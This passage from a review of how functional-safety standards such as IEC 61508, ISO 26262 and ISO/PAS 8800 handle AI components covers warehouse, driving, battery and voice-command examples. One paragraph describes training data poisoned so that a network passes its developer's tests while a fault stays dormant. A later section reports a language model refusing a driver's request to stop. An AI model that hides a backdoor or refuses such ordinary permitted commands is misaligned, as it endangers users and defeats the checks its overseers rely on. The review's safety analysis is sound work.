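Part 3 contains tables of techniques for each phase of software development, from specification to modification. Each technique has a rating at each SIL: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, or not recommended. A team that omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, must record its reasons. Letters in the row numbers, such as 1a and 1b, mark alternatives.

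The demands on test coverage grow with the SIL. At SIL 1, the second edition highly recommends tests that enter every subroutine. The tests should also execute every statement from SIL 2 and every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4, they should show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Together, the techniques determine a component's systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating expresses how much confidence the component's development gives that design mistakes won't defeat a safety function at the corresponding SIL.

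These techniques target the mistakes people make when they write specifications and code, such as an ambiguous requirement, a pointer to the wrong memory address or an untested branch. A technique is useful for a trained model only if the model can contain such a mistake and the technique would find it.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) raised this problem early for cars. It identified five areas where machine learning fits badly with that standard, which is adapted from IEC 61508. Machine learning can create new hazards, for instance when drivers rely on it too much. It has its own types of fault. A training set is always incomplete, so it cannot replace the full specification that the standard calls for. A single network that runs from the sensors to the steering has no hierarchy of components to check one by one. Finally, many of the required software techniques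 assume an ordinary programming language.

The second edition of IEC 61508 names AI in one row of its software architecture table, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system. From SIL 2 upwards, the table advises against this and against dynamic reconfiguration, where software rearranges itself during operation. Read strictly, the AI row neither bans a camera model that detects people nor sets any requirements for one. According to TR 5469, both rows are under review.

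### Techniques that carry over to the model

Annex A of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row. It separates elements that do the same job in any application, such as a matrix arithmetic library, from elements specific to one use, above all the model. Of the 27 rows on software architecture, it rejects one, leaves open the two under review and accepts the other 24, some with conditions. By that count IEC 61508 applies widely to AI, but the accepted techniques vary greatly in what they can find.

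The techniques that apply to the model itself mostly treat it as a black box. Error-detecting codes, for example, protect stored weights like any other data. In the warehouse example, they would fill the row on corrupted weights that neither team covered, provided someone requires them for the weights.

A diverse monitor compares the model's output with that of a conventional algorithm or a differently trained model. The annex adds that engineers should also consider diversity in the training data, a condition that conventional software never needed. Two networks of different design may both miss a crouching worker if neither was trained on examples of one. Graceful degradation also carries over to AI. A robot might slow down when the model becomes less certain, but this works only if the model's confidence values are reliable.

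For fault detection, the annex suggests checking for new kinds of objects, changed rules and inputs that no longer resemble the training data. Unlike the classical technique, which is meant to detect faults inside the machine, these checks are meant to detect changes in the world.

All nine rows on modification apply to AI. The annex adds that, before release, developers should list the events that would trigger a change and write a protocol for changing the model. New warehouse lighting could be such an event. If the model is then retrained, the existing row on regression validation, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, applies to it.

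Tracing requirements is more difficult. The annex gives the example of detecting every pedestrian and raises the problem of defining all the cases, including a person in a wheelchair. As an alternative, it cites IEC 61496, a standard for protective sensors on machinery, which breaks person detection down into measurable parts, such as a certain number of pixels that must return a value within a tolerance. A team can trace such a requirement whether or not a neural network meets it. However, the resulting function is simpler and only detects an object at a certain distance, without recognising it as a person. That's often enough for a warehouse robot, which should stop for a pallet as well, but not for a car that has to predict whether someone will step off the kerb.

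### Techniques that reach only the surrounding code

The rules on programming languages and coding apply to the libraries, but the annex calls them "very difficult" to apply to the model. For example, they limit pointers, recursion and interrupts, none of which appear in a file of weights. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is similarly limited. Formal proof works for portions of the code but hardly for a whole AI application.

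Certified tools also cover only part of the work. Developers usually train models with off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow, which makes certification difficult. By contrast, the annex describes TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a form the machine can run, as certified. Certifying the converter protects against conversion errors, but not against defects in the training software that have already distorted the model's weights.

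### Techniques that lose their meaning

Structural test coverage loses the most value when applied to AI. The code that runs a typical image network repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image and has few branches, so a single picture may execute nearly all of it. A team could report 100 per cent statement coverage after one test and still not know how the network handles crouching people. The annex accepts the measure for the code that describes a model, but notes that it is less informative there than in traditional code and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs can be difficult to achieve. This understates the problem, because even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

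Limits on the size and complexity of a software module need new units for neural networks, because the number of lines of code is a poor measure of either. The annex proposes counting parameters, nodes, connections or layers, but it gives no limits and no evidence that a network below some size would be safe.

The annex rejects only one technique outright, stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs. It gives no reason, and the rejection is questionable because many image networks process each picture without using earlier ones.

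The annex allows fault tree analysis if it covers data preparation, but Willers and colleagues doubt that the method is useful for neural networks. An engineer can put "model misses a person" into a fault tree and list missing data as a cause, but cannot list the specific inputs that will lead to it.

The annex marks many rows "applicable", but a note restricts its analysis to AI elements that comply with existing functional-safety standards. Its acceptance of black-box testing is therefore not evidence that such testing is sufficient for a deep network. TR 5469 uses a separate procedure for deep networks, which starts with a classification.

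### Three uses, six levels and three classes

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. A model can carry out a safety function, as when a neural network uses camera images to stop the robot. It can control equipment while a safety function without AI guards against accidents, as when a neural network steers the robot and a laser scanner stops it. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for example to write its code.

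A usage level then describes how directly the AI can affect safety. The examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A camera network triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks the scanner for early signs of wear |
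| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes the code for a maintenance display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A navigation model takes the robot close to people, so the scanner has to stop it more often |
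| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A stock-forecasting model runs on a separate computer |

The technology class describes whether engineers know how to make the AI safe enough. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are sufficient to develop and review the AI, as with a simple linear function. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, they know of no sufficient methods. One system can contain several classes. For example, the libraries that run a network may be in Class I while the network itself is in Class II or III.

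The level and the class together determine what to do. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I at every level. At levels A1 to C, Class II needs additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, because separation keeps the AI's errors away from the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning in operation.

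The scheme gives developers a strong reason to put a conventional safety function around the AI. If a laser scanner can stop the robot in time whatever the navigation network does, most of the difficult questions about training data no longer matter for preventing collisions with people. They still matter for how often the scanner has to act, and a navigation network that keeps driving towards people is at level C because it raises the demand on the scanner. The arrangement also needs a conventional device that can recognise the danger. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle, for example, but it can't determine whether a traffic light applies to a car's lane. TR 5469 acknowledges that technical supervision isn't feasible for some highly complex decisions.

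### Classifying a robot's protective stop

One worked example in TR 5469 is an autonomous platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, sends a stop command to the motor. The navigation software and the fleet's wireless link are isolated from the safety functions.

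The network is at level A1 because it belongs to a safety function and its output can stop the robot without human approval. The conversion to a scene and the distance check contain no machine learning, so developers can validate them under existing standards. The network's class depends on whether developers can find suitable methods for it. TR 5469 uses what it calls the three-stage realization principle to determine this.

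The three stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training) and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, divide each property into topics, select methods for every topic and derive acceptance criteria from them. They then need an overall argument that the criteria fit a general principle for accepting risk, such as reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. Dividing the work into stages ensures that data gets its own analysis, which the development phases of IEC 61508 don't provide.

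For the robot, the desired properties include specifiability, robustness and verifiability. Specifiability matters at all three stages, and robustness matters for the incoming data and the output. The example breaks verifiability at the output stage into four questions: how to assess the network's performance, how to relate it to standards for safety sensors, how to know that the verification is accurate, and when to stop verifying. The answers include measurements on single pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets, independent review, and a stopping criterion set in advance.

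TR 5469 puts the network in Class II because the same analysis can identify methods for the other properties. But identifying a method is much easier than showing that it reduces risk enough. The example contains no target for missed obstacles, no minimum amount of test data and no SIL. A sceptical assessor could accept every row of the analysis and still put the network in Class III, which means it should not be used for a protective stop. The classification helps organise the work, but it can't show whether this robot is safe enough.

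TR 5469 is a technical report, so it also contains information but no requirements. On the scale from 0 to 3, the second edition of IEC 61508 gets grade 0 for causes such as unrepresentative training data. Reading it together with TR 5469 raises this only to grade 1, because a company can ignore all of the many methods in TR 5469 and still comply with IEC 61508.

### What the third edition changes

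Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for Part 1 in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The catalogue still lists the third edition as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

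The entry for Part 1 mentions a clarification in the scope on AI, human factors and security. It limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. It gives clause numbers for the human factors and security requirements, but none for AI.

IEC's catalogue does not include AI in its list of main changes to Part 3, the software part. Some changes may help indirectly, such as new requirements on regression testing, which matter whenever a team retrains a model. The list also includes guidance on "data driven systems". In the second edition, this term refers to general-purpose programs that engineers configure with application data, such as a table of limits, so the phrase alone does not show that the guidance covers machine learning.

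The 2025 draft scope of Part 1, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment under the same title as the standard, was more specific. The draft applied IEC 61508 to Class I software, and to Class II software together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It gave no such rule for Class III software, but allowed SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. The matching sentence in BSI's draft scope of Part 3 names all three classes but is cut off before it states what applies to Classes II and III. The final wording may differ from both drafts.

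If the rule in Part 1 is kept, the third edition will cover a Class II model only as well as TS 22440 does. TS 22440 is a planned technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says it is needed because existing cross-industry functional-safety standards do not comprehensively address AI. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 of TS 22440 is meant to set requirements on risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use together with functional-safety standards. These requirements could raise many AI rows from grade 1 to grade 2 or 3, depending on whether they include acceptance criteria.

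Parts 1 and 2 of TS 22440 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3, which contains the examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still demand changes at that stage. A manufacturer who needs a certificate now should therefore agree in writing with the assessor on which AI requirements apply, since neither the second edition nor TR 5469 supplies them.

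### What IEC 61508 leaves out on malicious action

IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis. Beyond that analysis, according to IEC's entries for the third edition, the standard sets no requirements on malicious action arising from a security risk. The entries refer readers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. The draft scope at BSI said protective measures are essential in all relevant phases once an assessment has identified a foreseeable threat, but it did not specify the measures.

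Security specialists protect the network and the passwords, and safety engineers assume that the controller runs the program they approved. This division of labour is older than machine learning and works reasonably well against an intruder who switches off a safety controller. An attack on training data undermines the engineers' assumption, because the model they approved may already be compromised. TR 5469 describes data poisoned so that the network behaves correctly on normal test images and passes the developer's own tests while the problem stays dormant. The danger is greater when a company trains its model on somebody else's computers. One countermeasure in TR 5469 is to prune the network and retrain it lightly on data the company has protected itself.

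An assessor should therefore split the row on hostile inputs, grading the search for threats separately from their control. IEC 61508 requires the search, which merits grade 2. Control gets no credit unless the methodology also includes a security standard, and the assessor must then check whether that standard covers training data as well as networks and access rights. The proposal for TS 22440 at BSI includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, but these may not be requirements.

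### Railways: more guidance, the same requirements

The European railway-software standard EN 50716 has a row for AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. In April 2026 the European electrotechnical standards committee, CENELEC, circulated a draft amendment about AI for comment by 26 June. According to its foreword, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the amendment introduces no new technical requirements. The committee explains that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage, so there is little mature material to refer to. The third edition of IEC 61508 refers developers to outside documents for this material, whereas the railway committee keeps its existing restrictions and explains them.

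According to the draft, test coverage is harder to establish for machine learning than in conventional development, where traceable requirements let engineers state which requirements and components their tests have covered. The behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from training data, which probably represent the possible inputs incompletely. Testers therefore have neither a list of components that correspond to requirements nor a complete list of situations, so they can't easily say what share they have tested. The draft adds that static analysis can't make up for this, because the structure of the trained software can't be analysed.

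The draft lists this as one of four hard challenges. The others are obtaining sufficiently complete and accurate training data, confirming that the model has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality. According to the draft, nobody can yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, will solve these challenges. That judgement would put a learned railway safety function in Class III of TR 5469, although TR 5469 puts a car's pedestrian-detection network in Class II. The two committees know much the same techniques but differ in how much proof they want before relying on them.

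The railway draft is more permissive about AI in development. Its table of architecture techniques applies to functions that run on the train or in the signalling system, not directly to support tools. Developers may therefore use AI to structure requirements, draft code or choose test cases, subject to the existing rules on tools. These rules divide tools into those whose output cannot end up in the running software (T1, such as a text editor), testing tools that may overlook a defect (T2), and tools that produce part of the software (T3, such as a compiler). The draft notes that AI can occur in all three classes.

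A cloud-based tool may change without its users noticing, so if a language model wrote part of the signalling code, engineers investigating a defect two years later may be unable to reproduce the model's output. The draft advises recording the versions of models, datasets and outside services, and considering whether to keep local copies. It also calls for attention to the independence of roles. If the same language model writes both the code and its test, it may misread a requirement and write a test that the wrong code passes.

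IEC 61508 has stricter requirements for tools in general. The 2025 IEC draft has an annex of requirements for confidence in off-line support tools, which developers use before the system goes into operation. The annex covers planning, classification by use and user documentation, among other things, and is also in the list of changes for the final vote. A language model that writes safety code is such a tool, so the third edition's requirements should apply to its use, even though the list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI.

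## Do the automotive standards cover both when used together?

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. Together the three address most of the causes on the published lists. But each depends on work that other teams do under the other two, and the published cases suggest that teams can miss hazards when one hands work over to another.

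### How the three documents divide the causes

Developers who follow ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that could make the vehicle deviate from it. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give potholes as an example of what this approach can miss. If nobody has written a requirement for an automated car to slow down on a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so the analysis produces no safety measure against it.

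ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour may be inadequate, as with the pothole, or a component may be inadequately specified or perform inadequately, as when a camera network misses pedestrians at dusk. The standard also covers drivers who stop paying attention or who believe the system is on when it is off, but not people who deliberately tamper with it. ISO does not intend it for established systems such as airbags and stability control, which already have trusted design and test methods.

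In the introduction to the standard, ISO (2022) accepts that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. A table in the introduction assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, attacks on the vehicle's security to ISO/SAE 21434, and eye damage from a lidar beam to a laser-safety standard. An assessor therefore needs a fourth document to cover the row on hostile inputs.

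ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 to address the system's insufficiencies. An annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which Salay and colleagues had pointed out in 2017. The specification also applies to some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 is limited to functions that need awareness of their surroundings to be safe.

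According to BSI's published scope, ISO/PAS 8800 covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, including the trained model. This would include the corrupted weights that neither team noticed in the warehouse example. A separate clause covers training data, from dataset requirements and design through verification to maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of the dataset. On the scale from 0 to 3, coverage of unrepresentative training data rises from grade 0 under ISO 26262 alone to at least grade 2.

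Whether the specification reaches grade 3 depends on the project. ISO says that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. It also has no guidelines specific to software tools that use AI, so a team that uses a language model to write vehicle code has to rely on the general rules for tools in ISO 26262.

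All three documents may change. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the British edition of ISO 21448, is current but under review. The training firm Omnex (2026) expects the third edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* is an entry for a technical report that the international committee began only in June 2026. For now, most worked examples come from companies and researchers.

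### What passes between the vehicle and the AI system

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers responsible for the whole vehicle carry it out under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that the AI team should derive its own requirements from these allocated requirements, the functional requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, the desired safety properties (such as robustness), the safety analyses of the AI system, and any insufficiencies found in operation.

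The input definition contains assumptions that both teams have to share. If the vehicle team assumes the car will never drive itself in snow, the AI team may leave snow out of the training data. Somebody then has to make sure the self-driving function switches off when it snows.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800. A conventional program that prepares the model's inputs stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the same AI system.

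The AI team also has to tell the vehicle team when it cannot meet a requirement because suitable data are scarce, the model doesn't generalise well enough, or the evidence is too weak. The vehicle team then has to change the design, for example by restricting the operating domain or adding a different kind of sensor.

After release, developers collect field data under ISO/PAS 8800, evaluate the risk and, where necessary, retrain the model. They must get the modified system approved again before it goes back into operation. If cars start to misread a new type of scooter, for example, the AI team can add examples of it to the training data. The vehicle team needs the same information because it may have to lower the cars' speed until the new model is ready.

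The exchange depends on the vehicle team first allocating safety requirements to the AI. ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as relevant to any AI that could foreseeably receive such requirements. If the vehicle team decides that a function is harmless, it allocates none, and the AI team has no obvious reason to apply the specification.

### How severity, exposure and controllability give an ASIL

Under ISO 26262, the vehicle team decides how much a function matters by rating each hazardous event on three scales:

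- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive. S2 means severe injuries with survival probable.
- Exposure runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. It concerns how often the vehicle is in the situation where a malfunction would be dangerous, and says nothing about how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. C2 means that the people involved can normally prevent the harm.

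A table in the standard converts the three ratings into QM or an ASIL. When all three are at least 1, their sum gives the same result. A sum of 10, which only the worst combination (S3, E4 and C3) reaches, means ASIL D. A sum of 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Abbaspour and colleagues give an unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D and the failure of both rear lights as an example of ASIL A. A higher ASIL also requires more independence in development and assurance, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

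For severity S2, the table contains these results:

| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| C2 | QM | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| C3 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |

An event rated S2 and C2 is therefore QM only if its exposure is E1 or E2. If the situation is more common than that, the event gets an ASIL, even though the injury and the chance of preventing it are the same.

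### A hazard in a function rated QM

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm applied this method to a hands-off driving feature. The car steers itself on divided highways, and the driver may let go of the wheel but remains responsible for controlling the car. This is Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A perception module that contains AI checks whether the car is on a suitable road.

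In their scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The module wrongly locates it on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

The ISO 26262 analysis rated the event S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so QM is the correct result for those ratings. However, the paper justifies QM by arguing that the event is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads. That argument doesn't fit the method, whose controllability rating already accounts for the driver's ability to prevent harm. If the exposure were E3, the event would be ASIL A, even with the same driver. The QM rating therefore depends on the judgement that cars are seldom on unsuitable roads, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not explain how they arrived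 at E2.

They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448 and again rated the event S2 and C2, but gave it no exposure rating. As they apply the standard, any event with severity and controllability both above zero needs an assessment of its residual risk, the risk that remains after the measures taken so far. The rarity of the situation can lower the estimate of that risk, but it can't exempt the event from the assessment. They also drew a cause tree, which works backwards from the collision, to show how a hidden learning problem in the perception module could contribute to it.

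Developers assess the residual risk by comparing it with an acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how they derive one under ISO 21448. They choose a rationale for accepting risk, select a benchmark that fits it, and calculate the limit from suitable data. One rationale is a positive risk balance, which requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Others include being at least as good as a comparable system already in use and reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

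Abbaspour and colleagues did not make this comparison. They assumed, for discussion, that the residual risk was above the criterion, and derived further requirements from that assumption. Their case is good evidence that a function rated QM can have a hazard that needs analysis under ISO 21448, but not that this particular feature was too dangerous.

The first new requirement was to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor. They developed nine requirements for the AI module from this as a proof of concept, including that it make no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation and that it request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80. They also mention a possible target for the vehicle of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the module would be allowed one false classification per 1,000 kilometres,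 which is a thousand times the target rate for undesired events. To meet the target, other safeguards or the driver would have to make 999 out of 1,000 errors harmless, and the nine requirements do not establish that they would.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, many people wrongly believe that QM components are free of SOTIF hazards. They don't measure how common this belief is, but its consequences would be serious. The screening rule they apply makes no exception for QM functions, so the standards as written do cover the hands-off case. But if a company uses the ASIL to decide which functions need any further safety work, it never analyses its QM functions under ISO 21448. The AI team then receives no safety requirements for those functions, and ISO/PAS 8800 is never applied to them. An assessor can check for this by comparing the list of functions analysed under ISO 21448 with the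 full list of functions in the vehicle.

### A battery estimator that needs only two of the documents

Some AI in vehicles doesn't need ISO 21448. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a neural network that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery. If the estimate is wrong, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. The network's inputs are voltage, current and temperature. Because it uses no complex sensors such as cameras, the researchers considered ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient.

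ISO 26262 covers the function as a whole and its conventional parts, including a simple monitor without AI that uses voltage and temperature to block an unsafe estimate. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. The monitor plays a role similar to that of the laser scanner that can stop the warehouse robot whatever its navigation network does. But Skoglund and colleagues point out that the network still has safety requirements of its own unless the monitor can intervene in every one of the network's failure modes.

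To find out which ones, they went through the typical sensor failures in ISO 26262. A sensor may deliver a value outside its range, a value with a constant offset, a plausible value that never changes, or one that oscillates. They assigned each countermeasure to the monitor or to the network, and the network remained partly responsible for all four failures. They also added two AI-specific concerns: the quality of the training data and whether the data remain valid over time.

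They tested how a published, already trained network responds to corrupted inputs. The network makes each estimate from 300 consecutive measurements, and they gave it recordings of a battery discharging. In each run, they forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or at 1 and compared the estimates with those from intact data. They covered bits 3 to 64 of the 64-bit numbers for voltage, current and temperature, a total of 372 combinations.

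Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The amount of damage to the input was a poor guide to the error in the output. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet temperature faults affected the estimates least. One high-order voltage bit stuck at 1 had a significant effect only below about 44 per cent charge. At higher voltages the bit was 1 anyway, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

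The experiment fills in an interaction row because a hardware fault of the type covered by ISO 26262 causes an error in a model covered by ISO/PAS 8800. It is much weaker evidence that the estimator is safe. Skoglund and colleagues consider underestimates the most dangerous errors, because a car may keep charging a battery that is fuller than estimated. But they measured root-mean-square error and absolute deviation, which do not distinguish underestimates from overestimates. The recordings also contain no charging, although they argue that a wrong estimate at the end of a discharge matters when charging begins.

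They have not yet evaluated the monitor, and their results are a reason to do so soon. The monitor also uses voltage, the input to which the network is most sensitive. If the two share a voltage sensor, a single stuck bit could cause errors in both at once. The two documents divide the work clearly here, but the safety of the whole arrangement depends on the untested monitor.

### Who breaks down the vehicle's risk target?

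Cars that drive without constant supervision present a harder problem. Werling and colleagues think existing standards alone are not enough to validate a system at Level 3 or above. They describe the framework BMW used to develop its first Level 3 system and get it approved. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the driver may look away from the road.

An AI team needs a safety target for its component, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Developers have to derive that target from one for the whole vehicle, which is what the public and the regulator care about, such as injuring fewer people per hour than human drivers do. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes they have already done this under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but according to Werling and colleagues, neither standard explains how.

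ISO 26262 has developers resolve every error they identify. This works for programming mistakes, but a perception system will always have some errors left. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into component targets for Level 3 automation and above. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this, and they note that it merely mentions the statistical techniques they consider essential.

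At Level 2, the problem is manageable because there is a driver. A lane-keeping system could jerk the wheel too hard for anyone to hold, but engineers can prevent this with a simple steering limit that uses no AI and is built to ASIL D. If the car drifts gently out of its lane, the driver will probably correct it. The developers may therefore accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate this rate in road tests of the whole vehicle, without setting a separate target for the camera network.

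At Level 3, the driver may not be watching the road when a hazard appears. For example, the car in front might swerve round a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must then brake in time. Werling and colleagues suppose that this happens once in 50 hours and that one in ten of the resulting collisions would be fatal. If they allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system can fail in at most one of every two million encounters. The figures are illustrative, but they show how demanding the target for perception can become, and test drives alone cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate.

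Under ISO 26262, the same event is rated S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The software team can use the ASIL to choose its methods, but an AI team can't convert it into an error rate. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't fill this gap. Werling and colleagues note that its methods do not vary with the integrity level, so a network with an ASIL B requirement gets the same recommendations as one with ASIL D. An assessor who grades the AI rows separately for each ASIL won't find stricter methods in ISO/PAS 8800 at higher levels.

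The proposed solution is to design the system so that safety doesn't depend on any single component. In the example, camera, radar and lidar each check for obstacles, and the car brakes if any two detect danger. The developers measure how well each channel performs, simulate the scenario many times with realistic errors, and compare the resulting injuries with the budget. The first design exceeded the budget for severe injuries from all scenarios combined. Limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane fixed this without changing the AI.

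Direct replies to the objection are hard to find in print. ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 confirms part of it, since it leaves hazard and risk analysis to other documents, including ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving systems, which was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Abbaspour and colleagues outline an alternative in which developers give the AI provisional targets, estimate the vehicle's risk during validation, and tighten the targets until the risk is acceptable, so they don't have to find the right targets in advance. But developers still need a reliable way to calculate the vehicle's risk from the AI's errors, which Werling and colleagues say the standards lack. Their objection therefore holds for Level 3 and above, though it matters much less for lane keeping or a battery estimator with an effective monitor.

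### Language models in vehicles

The three documents are least useful for language models that help to control a car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to use such models to turn spoken commands into driving actions. It concentrates on value alignment, which comes under ISO/PAS 8800, and latency (the delay before the system responds), which it treats under ISO 21448.

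ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent" of the system. It devotes only a few short sections to the subject and suggests several measures. Feakins and colleagues looked for an equivalent of each in work on language models:

| Suggested measure | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations of the model in general, or of its behaviour in the vehicle |
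| Ethical framework | Published methods for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable |
| Value specification | Written instructions in the model's prompt, still untested in safety-critical use |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback, which is costly and usually up to the model's developer |
| Robustness testing | Tests of how robustly the model performs a well-defined task |

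They consider these measures incomplete, mainly because a carmaker doesn't always control the model. A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can choose and document the data and test every stage. If it buys a general-purpose language model, it has no control over the training data and little access to the technical details, so it can't do most of the dataset work in ISO/PAS 8800. It can still choose between models, test them, write instructions and add safeguards around them.

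Feakins and colleagues wrote a safety argument for one hazardous event, delayed steering, but could not complete it. Methods for choosing a suitably aligned model are largely untested, the models they evaluated made errors, and it's unclear how a safety monitor would work. Because the measures are suggestions, the value alignment row gets grade 1 even with ISO/PAS 8800.

The experiment used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model selects a driving command. Four versions of the system, each with a different language model, received the same 30 spoken commands, ten each about highways, intersections and parking.

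| Language model | Same command as simple keyword rules | Mean response time | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly three kilometres in 105 seconds. A correct command that arrives this late can be as dangerous as a wrong one, even though nothing has broken, so latency fits the definition of a functional insufficiency. The requirement has to limit the longest delay, because a system with a low average delay can still sometimes respond dangerously late.

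Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for vehicles. The evidence for such a general claim is thin, because they tested only one model, on 30 commands, and abandoned an attempt with a second because it was too slow. Smaller or newer models may respond faster. The experiment does show that long delays can occur in this kind of system, which is all they claim for their figures.

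The second column of the table does not measure accuracy, because a model that disagrees with the keyword rules may be right. The rules respond to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, for example. Individual errors are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please" at an intersection, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three models chose to stop. Feakins and colleagues classify the refusal as a problem of value alignment, because behaviour that the developer built into a general-purpose model conflicted with what the driver needed. An engineer could equally call it a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, and might find that more useful, because a team can test the requirement "stop whenever the driver says stop".

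A conventional safeguard might be enough for this command. The keyword rules recognised it correctly, so a simple program could stop the car without waiting for the language model, much as the battery monitor can override the network. Other commands are harder to protect. When the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane, the transcription for Claude Opus 4.5 was empty, and the model chose a change to the left. A monitor could check whether the left lane was free, but it could not detect that the driver had asked for the right one.

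## Do hazard-analysis methods find both kinds of cause?

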